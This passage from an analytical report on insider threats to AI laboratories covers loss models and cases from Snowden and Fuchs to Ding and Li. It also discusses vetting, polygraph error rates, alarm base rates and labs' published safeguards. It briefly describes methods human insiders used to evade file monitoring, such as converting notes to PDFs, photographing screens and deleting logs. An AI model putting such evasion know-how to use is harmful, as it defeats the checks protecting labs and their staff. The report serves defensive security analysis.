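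Bunn thought that having more people might reduce the risk. A larger group can operate a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to carry out a sensitive action together, but a very small group may not have enough people. Having fewer people in the laboratory could therefore raise *p* if nobody remained who could check a supervisor's unusual requests. But in the hypothetical laboratory, an average of ten supervisors and five administrators can still open each secret, which is more than a two-person rule would need. With so many people able to notice something suspicious, shirking may be the greater danger, since each can assume that someone else will report it.

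Bunn also showed how much Sagan's conclusions depended on the form of the model. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force performs best with two guards and becomes useless with six. If each additional guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the force improves until it has about five guards, then declines slowly and never collapses. If the reduction is 5 per cent, the force quickly becomes almost completely effective as guards are added. Bunn found no public data that could show which version was right.

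Ghaffarzadegan (2008) turned Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation in *How a System Backfires*. In an earlier version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers have a limited capacity to supervise guards, so hiring more guards increases both the number of potential infiltrators and the chance that any one guard is an infiltrator. Security improves at first but begins to fall before reaching the target. Managers then hire even more guards, which makes the problem worse. A laboratory that went from 505 people to 55 without shrinking its security team might benefit from the same process in reverse. But the simulation cannot show that real organisations behave this way, because Ghaffarzadegan built the mechanism into it.

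Overcompensation could cancel some of the benefit of giving fewer people access. Managers might feel safe enough to move more projects into the central store or to let the remaining supervisors open anything that might be useful. The expected loss would then rise even though each supervisor was as trustworthy as before.

Sagan's warning also applies to staff whose job is protection. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. This shows why a laboratory should include its security staff and the reviewers of flagged transcripts when it counts the people who can open each secret. It does not show that guards are less honest than other employees, because the figure is given without the share of employees who were guards. If ten reviewers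 could search the whole monitoring store, the hypothetical laboratory's expected loss would rise from 3.0 to 5.0 per cent. On these figures alone, the reviewers would have to reduce everyone's *p* by at least 40 per cent to justify their access.

At a panel discussion transcribed by CISAC (2017), Stanford's centre for international security, Sagan said that his exchange with Bunn had made them realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. The two later edited a book on the subject. In an interview with Stanford News (2017), Sagan called insider threats "low-probability, high-consequence events" but also described them as ubiquitous in national security organisations. Both can be true, because even if each person's probability of betrayal, *p*, is tiny, there will be some betrayals among millions of people.

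## What do past insider cases show about people with wide access?

In the expected-loss model, insiders take everything within their reach. Past cases help to show how realistic that assumption is, and how much it matters whether an insider understands the material. The table compares two people who looked after computer systems, two who worked on the first atomic bomb and two who worked at AI companies. Snowden admits taking documents but has never stood trial. Courts convicted the next four people in the table. The entries for Li are allegations by his former employer.

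| Person and role | Understanding | What they could open | What they took | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden, systems administrator on contract to the US National Security Agency (NSA) | Strong on computer systems, weaker on much of the files' content | Files from many parts of the agency | About 1.5 million documents, by an official count | He named himself |
| Jack Teixeira, computer support for an Air National Guard unit | His job required little | A network carrying top-secret intelligence | Text and photographs of classified documents | The documents spread online |
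| Klaus Fuchs, theoretical physicist | Expert on the bomb's design | Scientific reports on the bomb | A detailed description of the design | Americans decoded Soviet messages |
| David Greenglass, machinist | The parts his workshop made | Workshop drawings | Rough sketches and notes | Fuchs's courier confessed |
| Linwei Ding, software engineer at Google | Expert on part of the system | Files on Google's AI data centres | More than 1,000 files, according to the indictment | Google noticed some later uploads |
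| Xuechen Li, engineer at xAI | Helped to develop the Grok chatbot | Not established | Allegedly the company's entire code base | A security review, according to xAI |

### Snowden and Teixeira

Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii, where his job included moving files and keeping systems running. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) that he copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. Snowden has disputed estimates of this size. The New York Times reported in 2014 that he had used a web crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, and left it running while he did his ordinary work.

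Edward Snowden could not have read 1.5 million documents in nine months, let alone understood them all. Journalists and outside experts spent years working out what the files meant. The NSA learned who was responsible for the leak only after he had flown to Hong Kong and the first articles had appeared.

Like Snowden, Teixeira had access to secrets through a computing job, though he had less technical power. He was a junior airman who helped maintain computers for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod, and the job came with a top-secret clearance. From 2022 he looked up hundreds of classified documents that had nothing to do with his work. He first typed out passages for friends on Discord, a chat platform, and later posted photographs of the pages. The documents spread to other sites, newspapers reported on them in April 2023, and the FBI arrested him a week later. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and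 received a 15-year sentence.

The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had known much earlier of as many as four suspicious incidents, including one in which he appeared to copy intelligence onto a note. Some told him to stop but did not report everything they knew to security officials. The unit had also encouraged its technicians to attend intelligence briefings so that they would see why their work mattered, which made it harder to tell which information they did not need. The Air Force disciplined 15 people afterwards.

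Both men resemble a laboratory's infrastructure administrator more than a supervisor. They had access because somebody had to keep the computers working.

### The plan to cut administrators by 90 per cent

On 8 August 2013, two months after Snowden's first disclosures, NSA director General Keith Alexander told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting its systems administrators by about 90 per cent. A Reuters report in The Fiscal Times put the number of administrators at about 1,000, including Snowden, and ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* gave the target as 100.

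Alexander argued that the NSA had been using people to transfer data and secure networks when machines would probably do it better. The Washington Times (2013) reported that a new cloud system would take over this work and that the agency would cut the system administrator posts over the coming years. According to Silicon UK's *NSA To Lay Off 90 Percent Of Its System Administrators*, the agency had planned to automate much of its data-centre work before the leak and now intended to do so faster.

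The security technologist Schneier wrote in *Protecting Against Leakers* that an organisation's best defence is to limit the number of trusted people it needs, though he thought the NSA was acting too late. Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* reported that some other experts doubted that automation was the answer.

In theory, the plan was more likely to reduce the expected loss from insiders than automating research is. Suppose each of the 1,000 administrators could open a share *r* of the agency's files, so that on average 1,000*r* of them could open any given file. After the cut, at most 100 could, even if each remaining administrator could open everything. The plan would therefore have reduced the expected loss if *r* had been above 10 per cent and those who stayed were no more likely to betray the agency. The hypothetical laboratory does worse because it keeps all five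 of its administrators. But even at the NSA, someone would have had to run the automated system, which would presumably have needed wide access of its own.

After the leak, the NSA began 40 security measures under the name Secure-the-Net. The inspector general's audit, the best public evidence of what happened next, examined seven of them in 2016. One was meant to reduce the number of people with privileged access, meaning rights beyond an ordinary user's, such as reading any file or changing who may read it.

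The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the NSA had not known how many people had privileged access. Officials had kept the count by hand in a spreadsheet they no longer had. Between July and September 2013, the agency removed privileged access from some users and required them to justify by email why they should get it back. It then reported that it had reduced the number of privileged users, but could not document how many there had been before or how many had lost access. Once users began to re-enrol, the number rose steadily, on a timeline that runs to May 2016.

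Much the same happened with staff allowed to move data on removable media such as USB drives. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the agency made everyone apply again, received fewer applications than its unsupported estimate, and counted the difference as a reduction. The number of approved staff then grew throughout the following year.

The NSA did better at limiting what each administrator could do. By December 2014 it had tiers that matched people's access to their tasks, and the auditors judged these effective. But they also found that the NSA had not finished installing software to monitor privileged users, and they saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. In its reply, the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and blamed the lack of planning on urgency.

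The public version of the audit leaves out the numbers, and its privileged users may not be the same group as Alexander's 1,000 administrators. The NSA may have employed fewer administrators by 2016, but there appears to be no public evidence that the number came close to 100. No one can tell whether fewer people had privileged access in 2016 than when Snowden left, because there was no reliable starting figure. A laboratory that wants to know whether automation has reduced its exposure will have the same problem unless it counts its privileged accounts before automating.

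The effect on leaks is just as unclear. Harold Martin, a contractor, had been taking classified material home for about 20 years when the FBI arrested him in 2016. Nghia Pho, an NSA software developer, did the same from 2010 to 2015. Reality Winner, a contractor who worked as a linguist, mailed a classified report to a news site in 2017. Three cases are too few to tell whether leaks became rarer. But Pho and Winner were not systems administrators, so even a complete success would not have changed their access.

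The closest precedent for protecting secrets by giving fewer people access is a plan that the NSA announced, partly carried out and never measured properly. It gives some reason to expect that an organisation under pressure to get work done will keep granting access after promising to cut it.

### Fuchs and Greenglass

Two Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, differed greatly in how well they understood the work there. A courier, Harry Gold, collected material from both on one weekend in June 1945.

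Fuchs was a theoretical physicist who worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts, so he knew which details mattered. He gave Gold a description of the whole plutonium bomb, including its materials and dimensions. He later said that he had written an earlier report from memory while visiting his sister, but prepared this one at Los Alamos, where he checked the figures against the files.

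Fuchs also kept spying after he lost that access. In 1946 he returned to Britain, and a new American law ended most nuclear cooperation between the two countries. He still passed on what he remembered, including early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Those ideas turned out not to work, so what an insider remembers can be outdated or wrong.

On the Sunday, Gold met Greenglass, an Army machinist whose workshop made moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that direct the blast inwards. Greenglass gave him sketches of the moulds. That September, Greenglass gave his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a drawing of the bomb and about 12 pages of notes, pieced together partly from other people's conversations. He testified that his wife had told him what Los Alamos was for, and that she had heard it from Rosenberg. Henry Linschitz, a chemist who had worked on the bomb's explosives,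 said in a 1966 affidavit that the description was too incomplete and inaccurate to have helped the Soviet Union. The description may still have helped Soviet scientists confirm parts of what Fuchs had told them.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying on the American project. By that estimate, years of spying by several people saved two or three years. Even with a detailed design, the country had to find enough uranium, build reactors to make plutonium and check that the information was genuine.

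Insiders without Fuchs's expertise can also be a risk to a laboratory. Greenglass, a machinist, was of limited use partly because he had to draw what he had seen. If he had been able to copy the theoretical division's files, he could have delivered Fuchs's work without understanding it. An administrator who can copy research agents' records may be able to take far more than Greenglass could.

The two men also became spies in different ways. Fuchs volunteered in 1941. Greenglass happened to be sent to Los Alamos by the Army, and Rosenberg then recruited him through the family. A recruiter who relies on family ties does not pick the person with the widest access from a staff list, the way recruiters do in the fixed-effort version of the loss model.

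American codebreakers read enough of the Soviet messages to identify Fuchs in 1949, eight years after he started spying. He confessed in January 1950, and his information helped the FBI find Gold, who led it to Greenglass. Britain introduced much closer background checks for sensitive posts soon afterwards.

### Ding and Li

Ding understood the technology he took and had permission to see it. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he wrote software that helped AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centres, and the company authorised him to see confidential information about the centres' hardware and software. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. At the trial, prosecutors spoke of more than 500, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files covered chip designs, networking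 and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, so they were more about infrastructure than training methods.

Google's software monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied text into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which the indictment says helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023 Google noticed him uploading more files, this time from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It searched his network history only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. It also found footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was abroad.

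In January 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that a jury had convicted Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the guideline range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret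 theft*.

The two sides disagreed about how many other people could have done the same. According to the indictment, Google restricted the secrets to employees whose jobs involved them. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that the defence said much of the material was open to a wide range of employees and contractors. The jury still found that Ding had stolen trade secrets, but its verdict does not show how many accounts could open them. If the defence was right, Google was relying on the honesty of a large group.

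Ding also seems to have gained little from the theft. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The loss model treats every thief as able to make full use of what they steal, but this case suggests that some are not.

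According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025), xAI alleges that Xuechen Li, who joined the company in 2024, took secrets in July 2025 after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million of xAI stock. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, xAI's complaint also alleges that Li renamed and compressed files and deleted his logs, that a routine security review after he left exposed the copying, and that he admitted it in a handwritten note with his criminal lawyer present.

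xAI won a temporary order barring Li from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its confidential information had been removed from his devices and accounts. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer accepted that the court would issue the order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself.

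Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI for the second time on 15 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate its secrets. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct, so it does not settle the claims against Li.

There is no equivalent of the NSA audit for Google or xAI, so outsiders cannot easily tell what either company changed afterwards.

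### Newer charges

A 2026 indictment describes a way around file monitoring. In February a grand jury charged three engineers, two of them sisters who had worked at Google and the third married to one of the sisters. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineers charged with orchestrating high-tech secrets extraction* (2026) lists processor security and cryptography among the subjects of the documents, so this was not a theft of AI research. Prosecutors say the three photographed some of the documents on a screen and signed false statements about what they had taken. If so, a company with complete records of file transfers could still have missed part of the theft. The family ties also matter because colleagues who are close may help hide a theft instead of reporting it.

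The other defendant is a former engineer on OpenAI's product team. According to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology. If the allegation is true, he wanted information that he may not have been able to get through his company account, and removing his access to files would not have prevented the recording.

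None of these accounts mentions transcripts or other records of research agents, and no one in them is known to have supervised such agents. That may be only because Ding's uploads ended in 2023 and Li's alleged copying took place in mid-2025, before agents did much of the research at the leading laboratories.

### How long did discovery take?

Google found Ding's first uploads 19 months after he made them. Snowden copied files for about nine months before he left, and Teixeira shared secrets for more than a year. Li's employer, xAI, was the only one to react within weeks, if its account is correct. Investigators used Google's logs to reconstruct what Ding had done, but by then he had had the files for more than a year.

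These cases probably make insiders look more dependent on files than they are, because remembered ideas leave little evidence. Fuchs is the only one of the six known to have done much damage from memory, and the Americans found him because they could read his handlers' messages. Famous cases are also unusually serious. A company that stops a theft early may dismiss the person and tell nobody, so these cases cannot show how often monitoring works or whether wide access makes people more likely to steal.

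The theft of a training method from an AI laboratory could also take longer to discover than the Snowden and Teixeira leaks. Snowden and Teixeira made documents public or shared them with people who did, so the authorities soon knew there had been a leak. Someone who steals a training method usually gains most if nobody finds out. However, the method might lose its value sooner than a military secret would.

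Nobody in the table had both Fuchs's understanding and Snowden's access. A supervisor who follows a dozen projects closely and can open all their transcripts would come closer to having both.

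## Is a small group easier to vet and monitor?

A laboratory can scrutinize each person much more closely if 55 people have access to its secrets than if 505 do. If the hypothetical laboratory spends $1 million a year on personnel security, it can spend about $2,000 per person before automation and $18,000 afterwards. That could pay for long interviews with former colleagues, or for a security officer who knows everyone by name and hears early about a divorce or a gambling debt. After a leak, investigators would also have fewer people to investigate.

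Closer vetting and monitoring would only need to cut *p*, each person's yearly chance of betrayal, by a fifth to bring the expected loss back to its level before automation. But recruiters can also concentrate on the same 55 people, and nobody seems to have measured how much betrayal $18,000 of vetting and monitoring prevents.

The shorter staff list helps investigators less than it seems to. When a thief takes one method, the suspects are the people who could open its records, and automation raises their average number from 12 to 15. If two unrelated methods leak together, investigators can look for people with access to both. If access is spread at random, that would be about one person before automation (500 × 0.02² + 5 × 0.4²) and seven afterwards (50 × 0.2² + 5). Narrow access makes thieves easier to identify because few people could have taken any particular combination of methods.

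Marked copies can shorten the list of suspects after a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' ISL4 measures include a unique marker in each person's copy of critical data, and "canary traps", which are slightly altered versions of a secret that show who leaked it. Varying four details, with two versions of each, gives 16 combinations, enough for each of 15 people to get a different copy. But a thief who explains the idea in his own words may leave out all four details. The laboratory must also make sure that its agents don't use an altered recipe to train a model.

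### How vetting works, and what it can predict

Standard commercial checks on job candidates typically cover only criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field based on interviews and a workshop. Even identity checks can fail. North Korean operatives have obtained remote IT jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs.

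A government security clearance goes much further. Investigators look at the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, employment and social media. The applicant fills in long forms, and lying on them can be a crime. Some agencies add a polygraph test, which records breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. The employer or government later repeats some of the checks, at intervals or when the person gains more sensitive access. When the person leaves, the employer closes their accounts, collects their devices and reminds them what they must keep secret.

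The early stages work only if something already visible, such as debt, can predict betrayal. Martin and Mercer write that many personnel security practices have limited empirical support, and they call the field immature compared with cyber security.

One reason is that betrayal is rare. Suppose better vetting halves *p* from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 23,500 people for a year under each kind of vetting. A laboratory with 55 people would need more than 400 years to produce that much data on one kind. Researchers also can't observe whether rejected applicants would have betrayed the employer, because those applicants never got access.

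Scientists have studied the polygraph more than most vetting tools, and the results are discouraging for screening. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that the number of errors depends on the test's accuracy, the threshold for failing it and how common the offence is. In its best-known example, an employer tests 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies. A fairly accurate test with a threshold strict enough to fail eight of the spies also fails about 1,600 honest employees. A more lenient threshold fails about 40 honest employees but lets eight spies through.

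Another limitation is that most polygraph studies test whether someone is lying about a past event, while a laboratory needs to know what an employee will do. The report, published by the National Academies Press, uses "predictive validity" for the accuracy of a test given before the event it is meant to predict. Even a perfect lie detector would pass an honest new employee who starts selling secrets four years later.

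The US Department of Energy runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The Congressional Research Service (2007) suggested that Congress might examine whether the department's new polygraph programme focused enough on a few people in the most sensitive posts. It also noted that many of the department's scientists were sceptical of the test and that little scientific evidence supported it. Testing fewer people reduces the number of honest employees who fail, but does not make any individual result more reliable.

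Federal agencies may not deny or revoke a clearance on polygraph readings alone, according to ClearanceJobs' *Decoding the Polygraph* (2025). They need other significant information, which can include what the person admits during the test. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from screening staff with lie detectors, so most private laboratories could not adopt the practice.

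Vetting is probably better at finding impostors and existing problems than at predicting who will change. Since most known insiders turned after they joined, the laboratory may get more from spending the extra $16,000 per person on later checks and help for staff. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who will betray the laboratory in the coming year have serious debts, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Even then, only 0.6 per cent of the indebted staff would betray it that year. Dismissing them all would be wasteful and cruel, whereas a confidential loan might remove the reason to accept a bribe. The same shortage of cases makes it hard to say how often such support would work.

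### RAND's personnel measures

The table lists the main personnel measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each insight security level. The last column is an inference about what changes when the staff falls from 505 to 55.

| Level | New personnel measures | With a smaller staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover research secrets | Little difference |
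| ISL2 | Exit procedures, security training, protection for staff who report concerns | Little difference, since these are cheap at any size |
| ISL3 | Screening of new hires, random spot checks, behavioural monitoring | Deeper checks become affordable |
| ISL4 | Disclosure of relationships that could allow coercion, compulsory leave and job rotation, approval for foreign travel, review of publications, searches on leaving secure areas, surveillance that combines door logs, travel and communications | Mostly cheaper, but each person on leave needs a stand-in |
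| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, tighter travel limits, possibly living on site | Housing becomes feasible, but each person who refuses is harder to replace |

The measures up to ISL3 would be familiar to a defence contractor. Those at ISL4 and ISL5 extend into people's private lives, and a company could more easily pay 55 people than 505 to accept this. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call clearance an imperfect defence against planted staff, who they say remain hard to detect at ISL4.

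Compulsory leave is harder to arrange for supervisors than for administrators. While someone is away, a stand-in takes over and may find something the absent person was hiding, such as a copying job with no purpose. The five administrators can cover for one another, but a supervisor who alone understands a project has no obvious stand-in. His agents may also keep following instructions he left, so two weeks' leave may reveal nothing unless whoever covers for him reads those instructions and asks what they are for.

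### Government clearances and foreign staff

Gekker and colleagues want governments to help AI companies vet people in sensitive jobs. The government could extend its clearance process to AI researchers, or it could run only parts of that process, such as checking for links with foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. They also propose that laboratories set up their own clearance-like systems and that agencies share unclassified information about how foreign states target laboratory staff.

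The paper's workshop had 14 participants, and seven other experts judged how difficult each proposal would be. Government-backed vetting ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. Some of the paper's contributors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but their disclosed conflicts mainly concern auditing, red-teaming and tools for overseeing agents rather than background checks.

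The paper cites Linwei Ding's theft from Google as evidence that ordinary checks may be insufficient. The example is weak because Google hired him in 2019 and his uploads began in 2022, so a deeper check at hiring would not have revealed the theft. Repeated checks might have picked up his business activities in China.

In another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) list wider access to government vetting as one way companies and the state could cooperate voluntarily. They expect such cooperation to improve security only in particular areas and only at companies that take part. A laboratory that refuses might attract researchers who dislike being investigated.

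Clearance would exclude many people who have done nothing wrong. The US government normally clears only citizens, and at ISL5 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit the most sensitive secrets to people cleared by a single country. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and some of these researchers have since become Americans. Still, a laboratory with a citizens-only rule would probably lose a large share of its best people.

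Suppose that 20 of the hypothetical laboratory's 50 supervisors cannot get a clearance, and the other 30 take over their projects. Average reach rises from 20 to 33 per cent, so a single betrayal exposes a third of the laboratory's secrets instead of a fifth. The expected loss from supervisors stays at 2.0 per cent a year unless clearance also lowers *p*. The 20 who leave take their personal knowledge with them, perhaps to a competitor abroad.

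Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive vetting can create single points of failure, slow research and put off talented applicants. Tailored checks would do less harm because foreign staff could stay, but investigators may struggle to check the records of someone who grew up abroad. American employers also must not discriminate by national origin, so a company cannot simply distrust everyone from one country.

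### An alarm that is usually wrong

Behavioural monitoring software records what each account normally does and raises an alarm when its activity changes. At ISL3, such changes include a jump in the number of files someone opens or a new way of accessing restricted records. Suppose that over a year the alarm flags 80 per cent of the people who betray the laboratory and 1 per cent of everyone else.

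If the alarm catches a share *c* of betrayers and wrongly flags a share *f* of other people, the share of its alarms that are right is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The formula does not include the number of staff, so with *p* at 0.2 per cent, about 14 per cent of alarms are correct whether the laboratory has 505 people or 55. A smaller staff only reduces the number of alarms.

| Yearly average | 505 people | 55 people | 55 people, 40% caught |
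|---|---|---|---|
| People who betray the laboratory | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Correct alarms | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| False alarms | 5.04 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All alarms | 5.85 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14% | 14% | 7% |

Fewer alarms are an advantage. Before automation, two investigators who together work 90 weeks a year could spend about 15 weeks on each alarm. After automation, they would get roughly one alarm every 19 months and could investigate it as thoroughly as they liked.

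The security team could also use the spare time to make the alarm more sensitive. Suppose a lower threshold catches 95 per cent of betrayers but also flags 10 per cent of loyal staff each year. With 55 staff, that produces about 5.6 alarms a year, slightly fewer than the old threshold produced with 505. The team would miss fewer betrayers for about the same amount of work. But only 2 per cent of the alarms would identify a real betrayer, and the team would investigate one in ten loyal employees every year.

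The last column of the table covers the case where wide access makes theft harder to spot. A researcher who normally opens one team's files stands out when she opens files from 12 other projects. A supervisor may do that every week, and his agents may open thousands of files in his name overnight. If the alarm therefore catches only 40 per cent of betrayers, the share of alarms that are correct falls to 7 per cent. Comparing administrators with their peers is also less useful, because each has only four.

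Insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them, according to Martin and Mercer, so requests for extra permissions could be a useful warning. But a supervisor who already has wide access may not need to ask, and one who does need to can often say he is covering for a colleague.

With a small group, the laboratory also has little chance to learn whether its alarm works. Even at the higher catch rate, investigators would see a correct alarm only about once every 11 years, and by then they might expect every alarm to be false. Staged thefts could help. A trusted employee would try to copy marked files, and the monitoring team would not know about the test.

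All of these figures depend on a *p* that may be far too high. If betrayal were as rare as the identified cases among Americans with security clearances suggest, about one person in 1.5 million each year, only about one alarm in 19,000 would be right. An alarm would then be very weak evidence that an employee is guilty, and the investigators' main task would be to clear innocent people quickly.

### Who notices, and who watches the watchers?

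Colleagues can see things that software misses. A supervisor under threat may look frightened, avoid a particular visitor or stop coming to lunch, and none of this appears in an access log. If one person runs each project, there may be nobody close enough to notice.

But colleagues often fail to report what they see, as Jack Teixeira's unit did. Agents also leave records that a human team would not. If a supervisor asks an agent to summarise a project he has no part in, the request is in the transcript, and an AI monitor can check every transcript. Monitoring can therefore catch some of what colleagues would have noticed about the supervisor's work, but probably little of what they would have noticed about him personally. A second researcher on the project would help with both.

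The people who monitor the staff also need monitoring, because reviewers who can search all the stored monitoring data add to the expected loss. Investigators can handle many alarms with much less access. For example, an investigator can see that an account opened 300 files from an unfamiliar project without being able to read them, and can request the contents only when there is a reason. A second investigator could approve such requests.

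Vetting files are also dangerous because they list people's debts, affairs, illnesses and relatives abroad, which someone trying to recruit an insider would want to know. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A file on the 55 people with access to a laboratory's secrets would be far smaller and, for a recruiter, far more convenient. The laboratory could ask a government agency or outside firm to hold the details and tell it only whether each person has passed, but it would then have to trust that organisation's security.

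Surveillance may also make people less loyal. In *Stripped of Agency* (2021), the management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues found in a survey that monitored employees were more likely to break workplace rules. In an experiment, participants who were told they were under surveillance cheated more on a task than the others did. Monitoring seemed to reduce their sense of responsibility for their behaviour. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly. Taking unapproved breaks or cheating on a short task is very different from selling a training method, so the study shows a plausible mechanism but not how much it would add to insider risk.

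How early monitoring detects betrayals matters as much as how many it detects. Resentment would have to be severe to outweigh effective monitoring. If monitoring stops 40 per cent of betrayals before any secret leaves, *p* would have to rise by two-thirds to cancel the benefit (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). If it only identifies thieves after they have sold the files, any rise in *p* makes things worse unless the threat of punishment deters enough thefts to offset it.

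Managers also have to act on the alarm. If only 7 per cent of alarms are correct, 13 out of 14 suspects are innocent, and suspending one of them may stop a valuable project. Waiting for better evidence is therefore reasonable in most cases, but disastrous when the suspect is guilty. Compulsory leave might help. If every supervisor hands over their access for two weeks a year at unpredictable times, the laboratory can bring a suspect's leave forward without accusing anyone or halting the work, provided the stand-in can run the project.

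### What laboratories say they do

The laboratories' public commitments mostly concern model weights, and their protections for research secrets may be stronger or weaker. Anthropic has published the most detail. Its early policy post *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have permanent access to the most important systems. An employee who needed access would give a colleague a business reason and receive access for a limited time. The post presents this partly as a defence against insiders.

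Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger ASL-3 safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. They limit how fast data can leave the network and require two people to approve access to model weights. They are mainly aimed at non-state attackers.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but from 14 May 2025 it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined insiders as "sophisticated" if they had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. By that definition, many infrastructure administrators and some supervisors would fall outside the standard because of their jobs, even if they used ordinary methods.

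It is less clear whether the exclusion still applies, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as requiring protection against insiders, and says it recommends that the whole industry guard against everyone up to the chief executive, at a standard comparable to RAND's fourth security level for model weights. That recommendation does not commit Anthropic itself, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still sets out industry recommendations separately from the company's own plans. The clearest evidence about Anthropic's own defences is still its February risk report, in which the company acknowledged that they did not cover sophisticated insiders, who matter most here.

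Anthropic trusts every full-time employee with the full version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out the company's safety goals. It removed details from the public version partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. Full access lets employees point out weaknesses, but it can also show a dishonest employee what to avoid. The roadmap reportedly also includes a plan to keep central records of AI development and use AI to search them for insider threats. That could catch a supervisor whose requests make no sense, but somebody would have to administer another central store of records.

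OpenAI described similar controls in a June 2024 post about its research infrastructure. Access to stored weights required approval from more than one person, and permission to use other sensitive resources could expire automatically. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had tightened their screening of staff and applicants out of concern about Chinese espionage. Neither account gives a failure rate or the number of people with broad access, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work.

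The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protecting a model's weights in line with RAND's third security level once the model could greatly speed up AI research, and the fourth level once it could automate that research. RAND's third level is the first intended to stop insiders. The recommended protection against insiders would therefore grow as agents took over more of the research, but it would depend on what the model can do, not on how many secrets each remaining employee can open.

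## Can access be divided without stopping the research?

Vetting and monitoring are meant to lower the chance that someone betrays a laboratory. Dividing the laboratory's records into compartments, each open only to a listed group of people, limits what such a person can take. This works even if nobody can tell in advance who will be dishonest, but it also keeps honest researchers away from records that could help them.

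### Dr Chen's question at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments stricter at each successive insight security level (ISL). In their example, Dr Chen wants to know how another team's training recipe depends on the data. At ISL1, she can log in and read the whole recipe.

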